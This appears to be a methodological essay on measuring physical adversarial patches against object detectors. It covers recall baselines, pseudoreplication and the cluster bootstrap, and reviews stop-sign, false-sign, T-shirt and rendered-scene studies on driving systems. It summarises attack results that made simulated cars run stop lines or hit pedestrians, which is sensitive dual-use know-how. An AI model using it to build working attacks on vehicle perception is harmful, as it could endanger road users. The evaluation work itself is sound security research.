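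The detection thresholds also affect the result. Fang and colleagues chose the thresholds that best balanced precision and recall on validation images, 0.948 for LINZ and 0.806 for COCO. A clean vehicle with a score of 0.94 would count as missed under the LINZ threshold, so the success rate should be reported with clean recall at the same threshold. The camouflaged vehicles scored below 0.55 in the LINZ scene-level test and below 0.71 in the COCO image-level test, so the detector might have found some of them at a threshold of 0.5. In most cases, though, the scores fall far below the chosen thresholds, which is better evidence of a real effect than the 100 percent success rate alone.

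### The case for small pilots

A claim that something is possible needs less evidence than a claim about how often it happens. If a detector almost never misses a clean bottle but misses a patched one four times in a row, the patch very probably caused at least some of those misses. A pilot like this can justify a larger test, and it can refute a claim that physical attacks on a detector cannot work at all. MohajerAnsari and colleagues call their test a pilot meant to assess preliminary transfer. Fang and colleagues write in their supplement that their camouflage has the potential to transfer to the physical world, but in their conclusions they state that it does. Their fifteen photographs of models in near darkness support the first claim better than the second.

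Even the modest claim depends on how well the tester has measured clean recall. After four clean images without a miss, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the detector's miss rate for clean objects is still 53 percent. At that rate, the detector would miss all four patched objects about 8 percent of the time even if the patch did nothing. After 20 clean images without a miss, the limit falls to 14 percent, and at that rate four misses in a row would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 tests. Adding 16 clean photographs takes little extra work and strengthens a pilot with only four patched ones.

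Selection is harder to rule out. Suppose a patch hides an object in only one photograph out of five, and a tester takes 20 photographs and publishes four. The tester has a 59 percent chance of getting at least four successes, and could then publish a perfect record. Bagley and colleagues object to isolated success cases because such cases "do not reveal the extent of the limitations of patch performance". Nothing suggests that either of the 2026 studies selected its photographs this way, but a reader can't check for selection in a pilot that doesn't state how many photographs the researchers took. Listing all of them, including the failures, would settle the question with almost no extra work.

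## Video frames as repeated measurements

A 15-second video at 30 frames per second contains 450 images, which would be more than most tests of a single view need if the images were independent. But they all share the same object, print of the patch, mounting, lighting and camera. If glare hides the pattern in the first frame, it probably hides it in the last. The video shows how steadily the detector behaves in this one arrangement, but very little about what would happen if someone remounted the patch.

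The unit to repeat is the setup, which is one independent arrangement of object, patch and camera. The tester may take one frame or many from each setup.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, placed a green vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas with a small patch on it. They recorded 500 frames of each scene and gave each frame to the detector YOLOv2 as "an independent input". They made 80 recordings with a patch, one for each combination of four patches (three optimised patches and a white square), five distances, two alignments of vase and patch, and two light bulbs. In 53 of the 80, the detector found the vase either in every frame or in none.

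Recording 500 frames averages out noise from the camera, as the researchers intended, but not small differences in placement. In a test of the Composite patch under LED light, with the vase 15 inches behind the Plexiglas, the detector found the vase in 0 of 500 frames when vase and patch were both centred. A Wilson interval based on those frames runs from 0 to 0.8 percent. When vase and patch were slightly out of line, the detector found the vase in 479 of 500 frames, or 96 percent.

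Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* gives the example of a butterfly that lands once on each of two plant species and lays 50 eggs each time. A researcher who counts the eggs as 100 choices gets a 95 percent interval for the butterfly's preference of 0.40 to 0.60, but counting the two landings instead gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.99.

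### The design effect

Let R be average recall over many setups, and let ρ be the correlation between two frames from the same setup. For hits and misses,

ρ = variance of recall between setups / [R(1 − R)]

ρ is 0 if every setup has the same underlying recall, and 1 if the detector finds the object in all frames of some setups and in no frames of the others.

The variance of an average of m frames comes from m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances between pairs of frames, all divided by m². This simplifies to

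variance = [R(1 − R) / m] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance for independent images, and the second is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates that variance. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give the same variance. With 450 frames and ρ = 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 449 × 0.9, or about 405, and the effective sample size is 450/405, or about 1.1.

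The table shows the effective sample size when a tester divides 450 frames among different numbers of setups.

| Setups × frames per setup | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 450 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| 10 × 45 | 11 | 20 | 83 |
| 45 × 10 | 49 | 82 | 237 |
| 450 × 1 | 450 | 450 | 450 |

One setup cannot contribute more than 1/ρ independent images, however long the recording. At ρ = 0.5 that limit is two, and 20 frames nearly reach it.

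The formula uses the same correlation, ρ, for every pair of frames. In a video from a moving camera, neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones, so ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. A tester with only one setup cannot estimate ρ, because 450 misses in a row could come from a patch that works everywhere or only in that setup.

### Resampling whole setups

The simplest correct analysis reduces each setup to one number, such as its recall drop, and treats those numbers as the data. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* recommends this approach for repeated measurements on one animal or culture, and notes that the approach often gives the same answer as more complex models.

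A cluster bootstrap also respects the grouping, and it works for almost any measure:

1. List the setups, and keep all the clean, control and patched frames of each one together.
2. Draw setups at random from the list, with replacement, until the new sample has as many setups as the original. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Calculate the recall drop for this sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

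In the vase recordings, for example, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero left each patch in place while they changed the bulb, so every mounting produced two recordings, or 1,000 frames. The table shows in how many of those frames the detector found the vase.

| Distance | White, centred | Composite, centred | White, out of line | Composite, out of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 1,000 | 426 | 979 | 2 |
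| 5 inches | 1,000 | 520 | 813 | 247 |
| 10 inches | 456 | 27 | 501 | 706 |
| 15 inches | 0 | 0 | 490 | 479 |
| 20 inches | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

On average, recall was 0.30 lower with the Composite patch than with the white square, which is an estimate of the pattern's own effect. If all 20,000 frames were independent, the 95 percent interval would be 0.28 to 0.31. Resampling the ten arrangements gives roughly 0.09 to 0.52. Even that is a little too narrow, because the bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are few setups. An ordinary t-interval on the ten differences runs from 0.03 to 0.56. The pattern probably did something beyond covering the vase, but the data barely constrain how much. (The arrangements also differ in distance by design, so separating the effect of distance from the luck of one mounting would take several mountings at each distance.)

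When setups share something, such as a place, the tester has to resample at that shared level. *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* describes this for animals observed over several sessions, drawing animals first and then sessions within each animal. In a patch test, the tester might draw places first and then mountings within each place. If every setup used the same print, resampling can't estimate how a second print would perform. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, notes that ignoring such dependence can also lead researchers to apply a conclusion to the wrong population. For example, a test of one T-shirt on one volunteer supports a claim only about that volunteer in that shirt.

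More places, people, prints and days therefore add more than extra frames. Suppose the recall drop varies between places with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and between mountings at one place with 10, while single frames add noise of 40. The variance of the average is

20²/places + 10²/mountings + 40²/frames

where each number is the total for the whole test.

| Places | Mountings | Frames | Standard error |
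|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 22 points |
| 1 | 5 | 450 | 21 points |
| 5 | 5 | 450 | 10 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8 points |

Ten places with ten frames each give a better estimate than one place with 450 frames, from less than a quarter of the images.

### Capture order

Conditions also change during a session. Suppose clean recall falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.70 over 20 captures as daylight fades. If the tester takes ten clean captures and then ten patched ones, a patch with no effect will appear to lower recall by about 10 points. Alternating clean and patched captures reduces this error to about one point. Repeating the order clean, patched, patched, clean cancels a steady change.

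A fixed pattern can still coincide with something in the scene, such as a flickering lamp or a volunteer who shifts their weight between shots. Randomising the order within each setup, with the control patch included, protects against changes the tester has not thought of. Marks on the ground for the feet and camera help keep pose and position the same. The tester should also remount the patch for each new setup, since a patch that stays up all afternoon counts as one mounting, even if it is filmed many times.

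Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero fixed the camera's focus, exposure and white balance and let each bulb warm up for 30 seconds, which removes several sources of drift. But they always recorded the unpatched vase first. Under the halogen bulb, the detector found the unpatched vase in all 500 frames at 10 inches, 298 at 15 inches and 499 at 20 inches. The dip at 15 inches lowers the measured effect of every patch at that distance. A second clean recording after the patches would have shown whether the dip came from the distance or from something temporary.

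### From frames to passes

A driverless car or a roadside camera captures many frames of an object before it has to act. If patched recall is 0.5 and the system gets ten frames, the chance that it misses the object in all ten depends on how correlated the misses are across frames.

| How the frames are related | Chance of missing all ten |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| Recall is 0.9 in half of the passes and 0.1 in the other half | 17% |
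| Fully dependent (all ten found or all ten missed) | 50% |

Average recall per frame is 0.5 in every row, so that figure alone cannot show whether the patch is a nuisance or a serious threat.

The tester can measure the outcome directly by counting passes. A pass is one complete approach, from the moment the object comes into view until the system has to act. Recall per pass is

recall per pass = passes in which the system detects the object in time / all passes

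The tester has to state what counts as a detection, because systems differ. An alarm may need a detection in only one frame. Driving software usually has a tracker, which starts to follow an object after several consecutive detections and drops it after several consecutive misses. Compared with a system that has no tracker, this makes an object easier to hide with a patch before the tracker registers it and harder to hide afterward.

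Judging whether a detection came "in time" requires a second measure, the distance at first detection. A car travelling at speed v and braking at deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, not counting reaction time. At 30 mph this is about 15 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 26 metres with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). If a patch shortens the distance at first detection from 40 to 20 metres, recall per pass may still be 100 percent under a lenient rule, but a car that brakes gently will run past the stop line. Passes with no detection should stay in the results as "never detected", since leaving them out would make the patch look weaker. D'Urso and colleagues used motionless 15-second recordings in their stop-sign test, and plan to measure changes in detection distance and errors in stopping position in later work.

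### Stop-sign attacks on driving software

*SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on driverless cars, tested three published patterns for hiding stop signs in a simulator with a full set of driving software. It combined five speeds from 10 to 30 mph with three lighting and three weather conditions. With the strongest pattern, ShapeShifter, the detector missed the sign in more than 90 percent of frames within 10 metres, but the car ran past the stop line only at 10 mph. The other two patterns never caused a violation, even though at 10 mph the detector missed the sign in every frame of the 50-frame stretch where the attack worked best. According to the review, the tracker had usually registered the sign from farther away and kept it in memory while the detector missed it.

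Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs and filmed them from the road in nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 metres, with at least 400 frames per range. They then simulated drives in which the software randomly kept or lost each detection at the rate measured for that distance. None of the existing patterns made the car run past the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. With no violations in ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26 percent at any one speed, or about 10 percent if the rate is the same at all three speeds.

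Wang and colleagues contrast this with a per-frame success rate of more than 70 percent for the most effective pattern. Others have repeated the contrast, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites it as a central reason for testing on real hardware. But the per-frame figures are raw miss rates. Wang and colleagues also report detection rates for an ordinary sign, and averaging these over the nine distance ranges in the same way shows that the patterns added little to the miss rate.

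| Detector and pattern | Ordinary sign missed | Patterned sign missed | Recall drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66% | 71% | 5 points |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 44% | 53% | 9 points |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 44% | 53% | 9 points |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 26% | 41% | 15 points |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5% | 5 points |

YOLOv2 never detected even the ordinary sign from beyond 20 metres, which accounts for most of the 71 percent. Much of the apparent gap between frames and driving therefore comes from comparing a raw miss rate with a drop in recall.

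The effect of missed frames also depends on the car's distance from the sign. At 30 mph, the car must register the sign by the time it is about 15 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign with the SIB pattern in 90 percent of frames, so the tracker had ample time to register it.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to work between the farthest distance at which the detector finds an ordinary sign and the braking distance, and per-frame success at the right distances did carry over to the car's behaviour. For RP2, the miss rate within this range rose from 33 to 85 percent, and violations at 25 mph rose from none of ten runs to all ten. For FTE on YOLOv5, violations rose to eight of ten runs at 30 mph and ten of ten at 35 mph. There were still none at 25 mph, because the detector missed the sign in only 4 percent of frames between 10 and 15 metres.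 A further change to the pattern produced one violation at that speed.

The simulation removes detections at random, treating the frames within each distance range as independent. In real video, misses tend to come in runs. A detector that misses 60 percent of frames would miss ten in a row only 0.6 percent of the time if misses were independent, but far more often if they came in runs. The simulation may therefore understate how often a pattern makes the tracker drop a sign.

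Second, the result depends on the tracker and on how hard the car brakes. Autoware, an open-source driving system, drops an object after five misses in a row. With its settings, the original FTE pattern caused violations in half of the runs at 35 mph with gentle braking and in none with hard braking.

The same study also tested an adversarial T-shirt on pedestrians. The original pattern led to collisions in 47 percent of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82 percent. This looks like a clear case of an existing patch carrying over, but the results give no collision rate for a pedestrian without the pattern. With YOLOv2, the original pattern caused a collision in every run at 30 and 35 mph. Those are speeds at which the researchers had left YOLOv2 out of their stop-sign comparison, which they limited to cases where the car always obeyed an ordinary sign. (Their first set of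 results, however, lists no violations with an ordinary sign at any speed.)

More recently, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to create a false stop sign by hiding a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and putting it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. They ran each configuration ten times with the driving agent Simlingo. A single pedestrian never made the car stop for a false sign, and neither did two pedestrians who stood still, each wearing half of the picture. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in its view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

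The comparison between standing and walking pedestrians supports the researchers' view that a false detection has to persist to affect the car (p = 0.03 by Fisher's test). The evidence that optimising the pattern helped is much weaker. With walking pedestrians, the optimised pattern stopped the car in five of ten runs, the plain camellia picture in three and ordinary T-shirts in one. Neither of the last two results differs significantly from the first (p = 0.65 and 0.14). On YOLOv5, the detector used to design the pattern, the optimised picture had a success rate of 33 percent and the plain one 0.7 percent, so the advantage may not have transferred to Simlingo.

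Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also applied Fisher's test to the numbers of stop signs and pedestrians that the agent reported in each frame. All six comparisons between one and two pedestrians were significant, but the p-values are too small because the counts come from successive frames within the ten runs, and only the runs are independent.

### Tests on production cars

Many cars on sale today remember a sign for a time after recognising it, a feature that most academic tests leave out. *SoK* found a similar effect in a simulated tracker, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found such memory to be common in commercial systems. Against a system with this memory, a hiding patch must defeat the detector during the whole approach, while a false sign needs to succeed only briefly.

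The same study found that published attacks could work reliably against certain functions of these systems but had low success in general. A high success rate against one function is therefore weak evidence of success against the others.

A simple way to allow for memory is to multiply a hiding patch's success rates from successive stretches of the approach. If a patch hides a sign in 80 percent of frames in each of five stretches, the product is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, again assuming independence. If the same passes succeed in every stretch, the patch could hide the sign in up to 80 percent of passes, so the product is a cautious estimate of the patch's success when successes cluster by pass.

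*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, a method for generating posters that detectors mistake for road signs. In outdoor video on sunny days, the detector reported a 5 km/h speed limit in 97.7 percent of frames. The researchers then drove two production cars past posters imitating a speed-limit or "Children Crossing" sign, ten times per scenario, while a passenger watched the display. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure the system's memory was clear so that one success would not be counted several times. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 percent of runs, so the success rates per frame and per run were close in this case.

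At night, the detector mistook the stop-sign version for a real sign in only 47.8 percent of frames, and least often at long range. The paper argues that a system with memory would still be fooled every time. That is plausible for a car that passes close to the poster, but the false detection might come too late to affect its driving, and the production-car tests were run on a sunny afternoon, not at night.

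In the study's simulated drives, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs but never for three earlier false signs. One of these, SIB, had fooled YOLOv3 in 98.6 percent of digital test images. The researchers attribute its failure to short range, because in outdoor video it worked only from about 15 metres, while DiffSign worked from 30. If the simulated car used a detector other than YOLOv3, poor transfer could be another reason, since SIB's success rate was about 20 percent or lower on the seven other detectors they tried.

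Real drives are slow to repeat, especially if the car has to leave the site after each run to clear its memory, so the light may change before the tester has finished. The tester can divide the runs into blocks, each containing one pass for every condition, including the ordinary sign, in random order. When the light changes, the tester can stop and run more blocks on another day, which also adds a day to the sample.

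## Photo collections, composites, simulators and reconstructed scenes

Photographing an object with and without a patch from every view takes a long time, so researchers often use substitutes. They may reuse a published photo collection, add the patch to existing photographs with software (a composite), render everything in a simulator, or rebuild a real place in 3D and add the patch there. The table compares an example of each.

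| Substitute | Example | Real parts | Parts made by software | Clean image at the same view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo collection | *APRICOT* | Patch, scene, light and camera | None | No |
| Composite | *REAP* | Scene, road sign and camera | Patch | Yes, at the views in the photographs |
| Simulator | PADetBench, by Lian and colleagues | None | Patch, scene, light and camera | Yes, at any view |
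| Reconstructed scene | AdvScene, by Yuan and Zhang | Clean photographs of the scene | Patch and new views | Yes, as a rendering |

### The gap between digital and physical tests

Patches that defeat a detector digitally are often much less effective when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), detectors' average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.66 when the researchers added patches digitally, but only to 0.90 when they printed them. Printing removed more than three quarters of the effect. The paper attributes the loss partly to noise in the camera images and partly to printed colours, which differed from the digital ones in 99.34 percent of pixels, though this figure does not measure how large the differences were.

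In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh changed one condition at a time, first physically and then digitally, to find where the two kinds of test diverge. They used one indoor scene with six objects, including a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. The patch was meant to suppress detections anywhere in the image without covering the objects. They measured YOLOv3's mAP, so a lower score meant a stronger patch.

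Changing the angle had similar effects in both tests. The patch kept working when tilted up to about 40° away from the camera, but failed when rotated more than 20° within the image plane. The digital patch was stronger in both cases.

The digital tests did not reproduce the effects of real lighting changes. Digital brightening had little effect on how well the patch worked, but in the real room the patch stopped working once strong light overexposed the image. The researchers had fixed the exposure time, so the camera could not compensate as many cameras would. Under coloured light, mAP with the patch was 0.40 in the room and 0.14 in the digital version, even though they had trained a small neural network to match the colours. They report this as a discrepancy of about 64 percent (the 26-point difference divided by 0.40). It is the largest gap they report and comes from one scene and one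 printed patch, so it should not serve as a general correction for digital results.

### Photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* avoids these problems of simulation because all 1,011 of its images are photographs of printed patches. Twenty volunteers took them with their phones in the summer of 2019, each photographing three of the 60 patches in at least five public places. Each patch appears in 10 to 42 photographs, with a median of 15.

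The patches are meant to make a detector report an object that is not there, from one of ten classes such as apple or suitcase, so the collection cannot measure clean or patched recall. A baseline would need the rate of the same false detections without the patch, but every photograph contains a patch and has no matching photograph without one. The paper suggests adding ordinary images from the COCO dataset, but those show other places from other views.

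The missing baseline matters most when any false detection counts, not just detections of the patch's target class. Detectors often labelled round patches as doughnuts or frisbees and square ones as televisions or books, and blank cards of the same shapes might have produced some of the same errors.

The paper reports much lower success in photographs than in digital tests. When a patch was tested on the detector it was optimised against, the rate of false detections with the chosen class fell from 50 percent in digital tests to 17 percent in photographs for Faster R-CNN, from 23 to 6 percent for SSD and from 39 to 3 percent for RetinaNet. But the patches were also smaller in the photographs, where they typically covered about 2 percent of the image, compared with 5 to 25 percent in the digital tests. The table shows the Faster R-CNN results by patch size.

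| Share of the image covered | Digital success | Success in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 7% of 100 | 15% of 333 |
| 10–20% | 64% of 120 | 100% of 9 |
| Over 20% | 83% of 80 | 100% of 2 |
| All sizes | 50% of 300 | 17% of 344 |

The photographed patches succeeded more often than the digital ones in every size group but less often overall, because nearly all the photographed patches were small. Pooling unequal mixes of views causes the same error. With the same mix of sizes as the photographs, the digital tests would have had success rates of about 9 percent for Faster R-CNN, 6 percent for SSD and 8 percent for RetinaNet, compared with 17, 6 and 3 percent in the photographs. Most of the apparent gap for chosen classes therefore comes from patch size. A real gap probably remains for false detections of any class, where the rate for small patches on Faster R-CNN fell from 80 to 41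 percent.

*APRICOT* also contains little evidence about wide angles. Nobody measured the angles when taking the photographs, so three annotators later sorted each image into one of three groups by eye. All three agreed on about 70 percent of images. By majority vote, 39.1 percent of images were within 5° of head-on, 59.5 percent between 5° and 45°, and 1.5 percent beyond 45°.

The paper reports that severely angled patches caused the most false detections of any class, by a large margin. For patches optimised against Faster R-CNN and tested on it, the rate was 42 percent head-on and 78 percent beyond 45°, but the 78 percent comes from nine photographs. Across all three groups of patches, Faster R-CNN made a false detection in 8 of the 15 severely angled photographs, with a Wilson interval of 30 to 75 percent. The corresponding head-on rate, 41 percent, lies well inside that interval.

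### Patches rendered onto real road signs

*REAP* starts with clean photographs and adds only the patch by software. It covers 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street images from around the world. For each sign, the researchers find reference points on its outline and use them to fit the patch to the sign's position, size and slant. They then adjust the patch's colours to the light in the photograph:

rendered colour = α × patch colour + β

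Here β sets the brightness and α sets the contrast, and both come from the sign's own dark and light pixels. The original photograph is the clean image for each patched one, with exactly the same view, weather and background.

The paper justifies this approach partly by criticising physical tests, whose samples are so small that "typically one cannot draw statistical conclusions from the results". That criticism is fair for most claims about individual views, although even ten clean and ten patched photographs can reveal a very large drop. A large collection reduces chance error but not rendering errors. With 10,000 independent signs, chance would shift a miss rate by at most about 1 percentage point, whereas leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack success rate by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF.

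*REAP* chose its rendering method using 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch. The researchers rendered the patch onto each clean photograph and compared the rendered patch's corners and colours with those of the printed one. The comparison shows that the rendering looks right, but not that a detector responds to it as it does to the printed patch. Running the detectors on the same 44 pairs would have tested this directly, though roughly.

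The main results show the percentage of signs missed by three detectors without special training against patches.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 |
| One, 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| One, 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches each | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 |

The smallest patch lowered recall by 11 to 18 points, and the paper concludes that patches on road signs are less dangerous than earlier work suggested. These drops include the effect of covering part of the sign. The same software could render blank patches to measure that effect separately, with almost no extra work.

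A version of DINO that the researchers trained on patched images missed 9.4 percent of clean signs but only 1.8 percent of signs with the smallest patch. Without the clean baseline, the second figure would have looked like a straightforward success. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the patches used in training.

*REAP* also compares its results with a simpler digital test, which pastes a drawing of a sign onto a random background. The comparison uses 11 sign classes grouped by shape and size. Clean miss rates in the two tests differed by no more than half a point for all three ordinary detectors. With the smallest patch, however, the conditional attack success rate was much higher in the simple test than on real signs: 73 versus 39 percent for Faster R-CNN, 89 versus 39 percent for YOLOF, and 57 versus 28 percent for DINO. Sign classes also ranked differently in the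 two tests, so the simple test was a poor guide to which signs were most vulnerable.

(The paper's text gives the rise in misses for these 11 classes as 8 to 12 points, but the figures in its table imply 23 to 31. The higher figures weaken its conclusion that the smallest patch has only a modest effect.)

The collection can only contain views that someone has already photographed. Its main results combine all these views, although each sign's fitted shape gives some indication of its slant and could help sort signs into view bins. Patch size is approximate because the researchers assumed one standard size for each type of sign. If they treated a 24-inch stop sign as a 36-inch one, a nominal 10-inch patch would measure only 6.7 inches at the sign's true scale.

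### Driving simulators

A simulator can place the camera anywhere and repeat the same scene with a different pattern on the object. PADetBench, the benchmark by Lian and colleagues, uses CARLA to compare 23 published attacks on 48 detectors. For each attack in the main test, it renders 7,200 images, one for each combination of three objects, ten types of weather, two elevations, eight azimuths, five distances and three locations. Matching clean and random-noise sets provide a baseline and a control for each view.

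Patterns aimed at vehicles lowered detectors' average recall by up to 50 percent, while those aimed at people lowered it by less than 20 percent. One vehicle pattern, ACTIVE, had a success rate above 70 percent, but others stayed below 20 percent. Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle patterns do better because designers optimised many of them on 3D models, while most patterns for people are flat patches.

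Each combination of elevation, azimuth and distance has 90 images, enough to detect a moderate recall drop if they were independent. They are not independent, because they show only three objects in three locations in ten weather conditions. Eight azimuths are also too few to locate a sudden change in recall. If they are evenly spaced, they are 45° apart, whereas the first patch in the seven-angle test by Tarchoun and colleagues lost most of its effect within 30°.

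The attacks were weaker in simulation than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and more demanding conditions, which is plausible. But the comparison can't show how accurate the simulator is, because the detectors, views and objects also changed. Testing its accuracy would require photographing the same printed patterns from the same views and running the same detector on the photographs.

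Light is hard to simulate, as it was in Schack and colleagues' digital tests. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), researchers tried to model how CARLA's lighting changes a patch's colours, then gave up and switched the lighting off for the patches. The patches therefore kept the same colours in sunshine and shadow, whereas a printed patch's colours change with the light.

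A simulator can also change the clean baseline. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that publicly available versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 performed worse on CARLA images because the images differ from real ones. Measuring clean recall in the simulator from the same views keeps misses that occur without the patch out of the recall drop. The drop still may not transfer to real images, because an object that the detector barely finds in simulation may be easier to hide than a real one.

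### Rebuilding a real scene with AdvScene

Yuan and Zhang designed AdvScene, published in May 2026, to combine a real location with a simulator's freedom of view. It measures a patch in four steps:

1. Photograph the clean scene from many positions and reconstruct it as a 3D Gaussian splatting model, made up of coloured blobs.
2. Choose one view, called the anchor view, and optimise a flat patch for it with an existing method.
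3. Embed that patch in the 3D model and keep it fixed.
4. Render the scene with and without the patch from other views, run the detector on both sets, and compare the failure rates.

Embedding the patch is difficult because the only patched image comes from the anchor view. Many arrangements of blobs look right from there but wrong from the side, such as one where the patch floats in front of the sign. AdvScene recolours the blobs already on the object's surface and adds new ones to carry the fine pattern. It fits a plane to the surface and limits how far the new blobs can move from that plane. It also compares clean and patched renderings from other views and penalises any change outside the patch.

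For each view bin, Yuan and Zhang report the attack gain:

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it

If failure means that the detector misses the object, attack gain equals clean recall minus patched recall. For patches that hide objects, attack gain is therefore the same as the recall drop measured against a same-view baseline.

The study tested two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, on 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from all around, and on 28 Waymo driving scenes with road signs. It varied nine settings: azimuth, elevation, distance, three camera rotations, zoom, and horizontal and vertical shifts of the image. Each setting had 91 values, with three noisy versions of each value, making 2,457 views per scene.

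On the CO3D scenes, the attack gain for both detectors fell as the camera moved far from the anchor view, zoomed out or shifted the object within the image. Rolling the camera had less effect, because it rotates the patch without making it smaller or more slanted. The two detectors differed in the size of the gain and in which changes reduced it most. On the Waymo scenes, the gain was more uneven, fell faster, and often differed between the two directions of movement. When the anchor view is already slanted, moving the camera one way reduces the sign's slant and moving it the other way increases it.

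Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture and RT-DETR more on the whole object and its surroundings. They did not test this explanation. They plot the detector results as curves without listing the values, so readers can only estimate the recall drop at a given angle.

At each value of a setting, the Waymo test has 84 patched images, but they come from only 28 scenes, so they are not 84 independent samples. Twenty-eight scenes are fewer than the 37 to 65 matched pairs needed to detect a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.70. The sweeps also change one setting at a time, so they cannot show whether a wide angle matters more at long distance than close up.

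The patches are also specific to their scenes. In a separate test on image classifiers, Yuan and Zhang optimised patches in one scene and moved them to the same kind of object in another, and the attack success rate fell almost to the clean rate. AdvScene's main results therefore apply to an attacker who has prepared a patch for a particular place.

### How well AdvScene predicts photographs

Yuan and Zhang checked AdvScene against photographs of seven real objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed a patch for each object, took about 305 photographs per scene, and rendered the 3D model from the same estimated camera positions. They also tested a flat overlay, which adjusts the patch for each view and pastes it onto a clean rendering instead of embedding it in the 3D model. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

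| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 31.71 | 57.66 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71 | 63.74 | 44.47 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 53.40 | 47.19 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 61.63 | 55.60 |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
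| All | All | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

The paper defines agreement as 100 percent minus the absolute difference between the rendered and physical success rates. Overall, AdvScene's success rate was 0.70 percentage points higher than the physical rate, an agreement of 99.30 percent. The overlay's rate was 6.46 points higher, an agreement of 93.54 percent.

These overall figures compare averages, so an overestimate in one bin can cancel an underestimate in another. At distances below 1 metre and angles beyond 45°, the patch almost never worked in photographs, but the overlay predicted success in 60 percent of images. Agreement in that bin was only 40 percent, but overall agreement still reached 93.54 percent because the overlay underestimated success in six of the other seven bins.

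Changing the weights can reverse the overall ranking. If each of the eight bins counts equally, the average success rate is 39.3 percent in photographs, 43.2 percent with AdvScene and 42.1 percent with the overlay. The overlay then has the better overall agreement, 97.2 percent against 96.1, yet its typical error within a bin is 19 points, compared with 6 for AdvScene. The average absolute error across bins is therefore a better summary than overall agreement, and the largest error is worth reporting separately.

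AdvScene was accurate up to 3 metres, with an error of at most about 5 points. Beyond 3 metres it overestimated success by 17 and 15 points, and agreement fell to about 83 and 85 percent. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the object's smaller size in the image, which makes errors in the reconstruction and camera position matter more. They say they focus on near and medium distances when interpreting the larger tests. But they report distance in those tests as a multiple of the anchor distance, so readers cannot tell which results fall within 3 metres. A car's camera usually sees a road sign from much farther than 3 metres, although a large sign at 10 metres may fill as much of the image as a small object at 3 metres.

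Even when the photographs and AdvScene's renderings agree well within a bin, they may disagree on individual images. Based on the overall success rates alone, the two could have had the same outcome in anywhere from 9 to 99 percent of matched pairs. Yuan and Zhang have the pairs, so they could use a two-by-two table, like the one for clean and patched images, to report how often the outcomes match.

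In photographs taken from beyond 45°, the patch succeeded 0.19 percent of the time at less than 1 metre and 66.89 percent of the time at 1 to 3 metres, the highest rate in the table. Distance alone is unlikely to cause such a jump. There were only seven objects, so the two distance bins may contain different ones. Results for each object would show whether they do.

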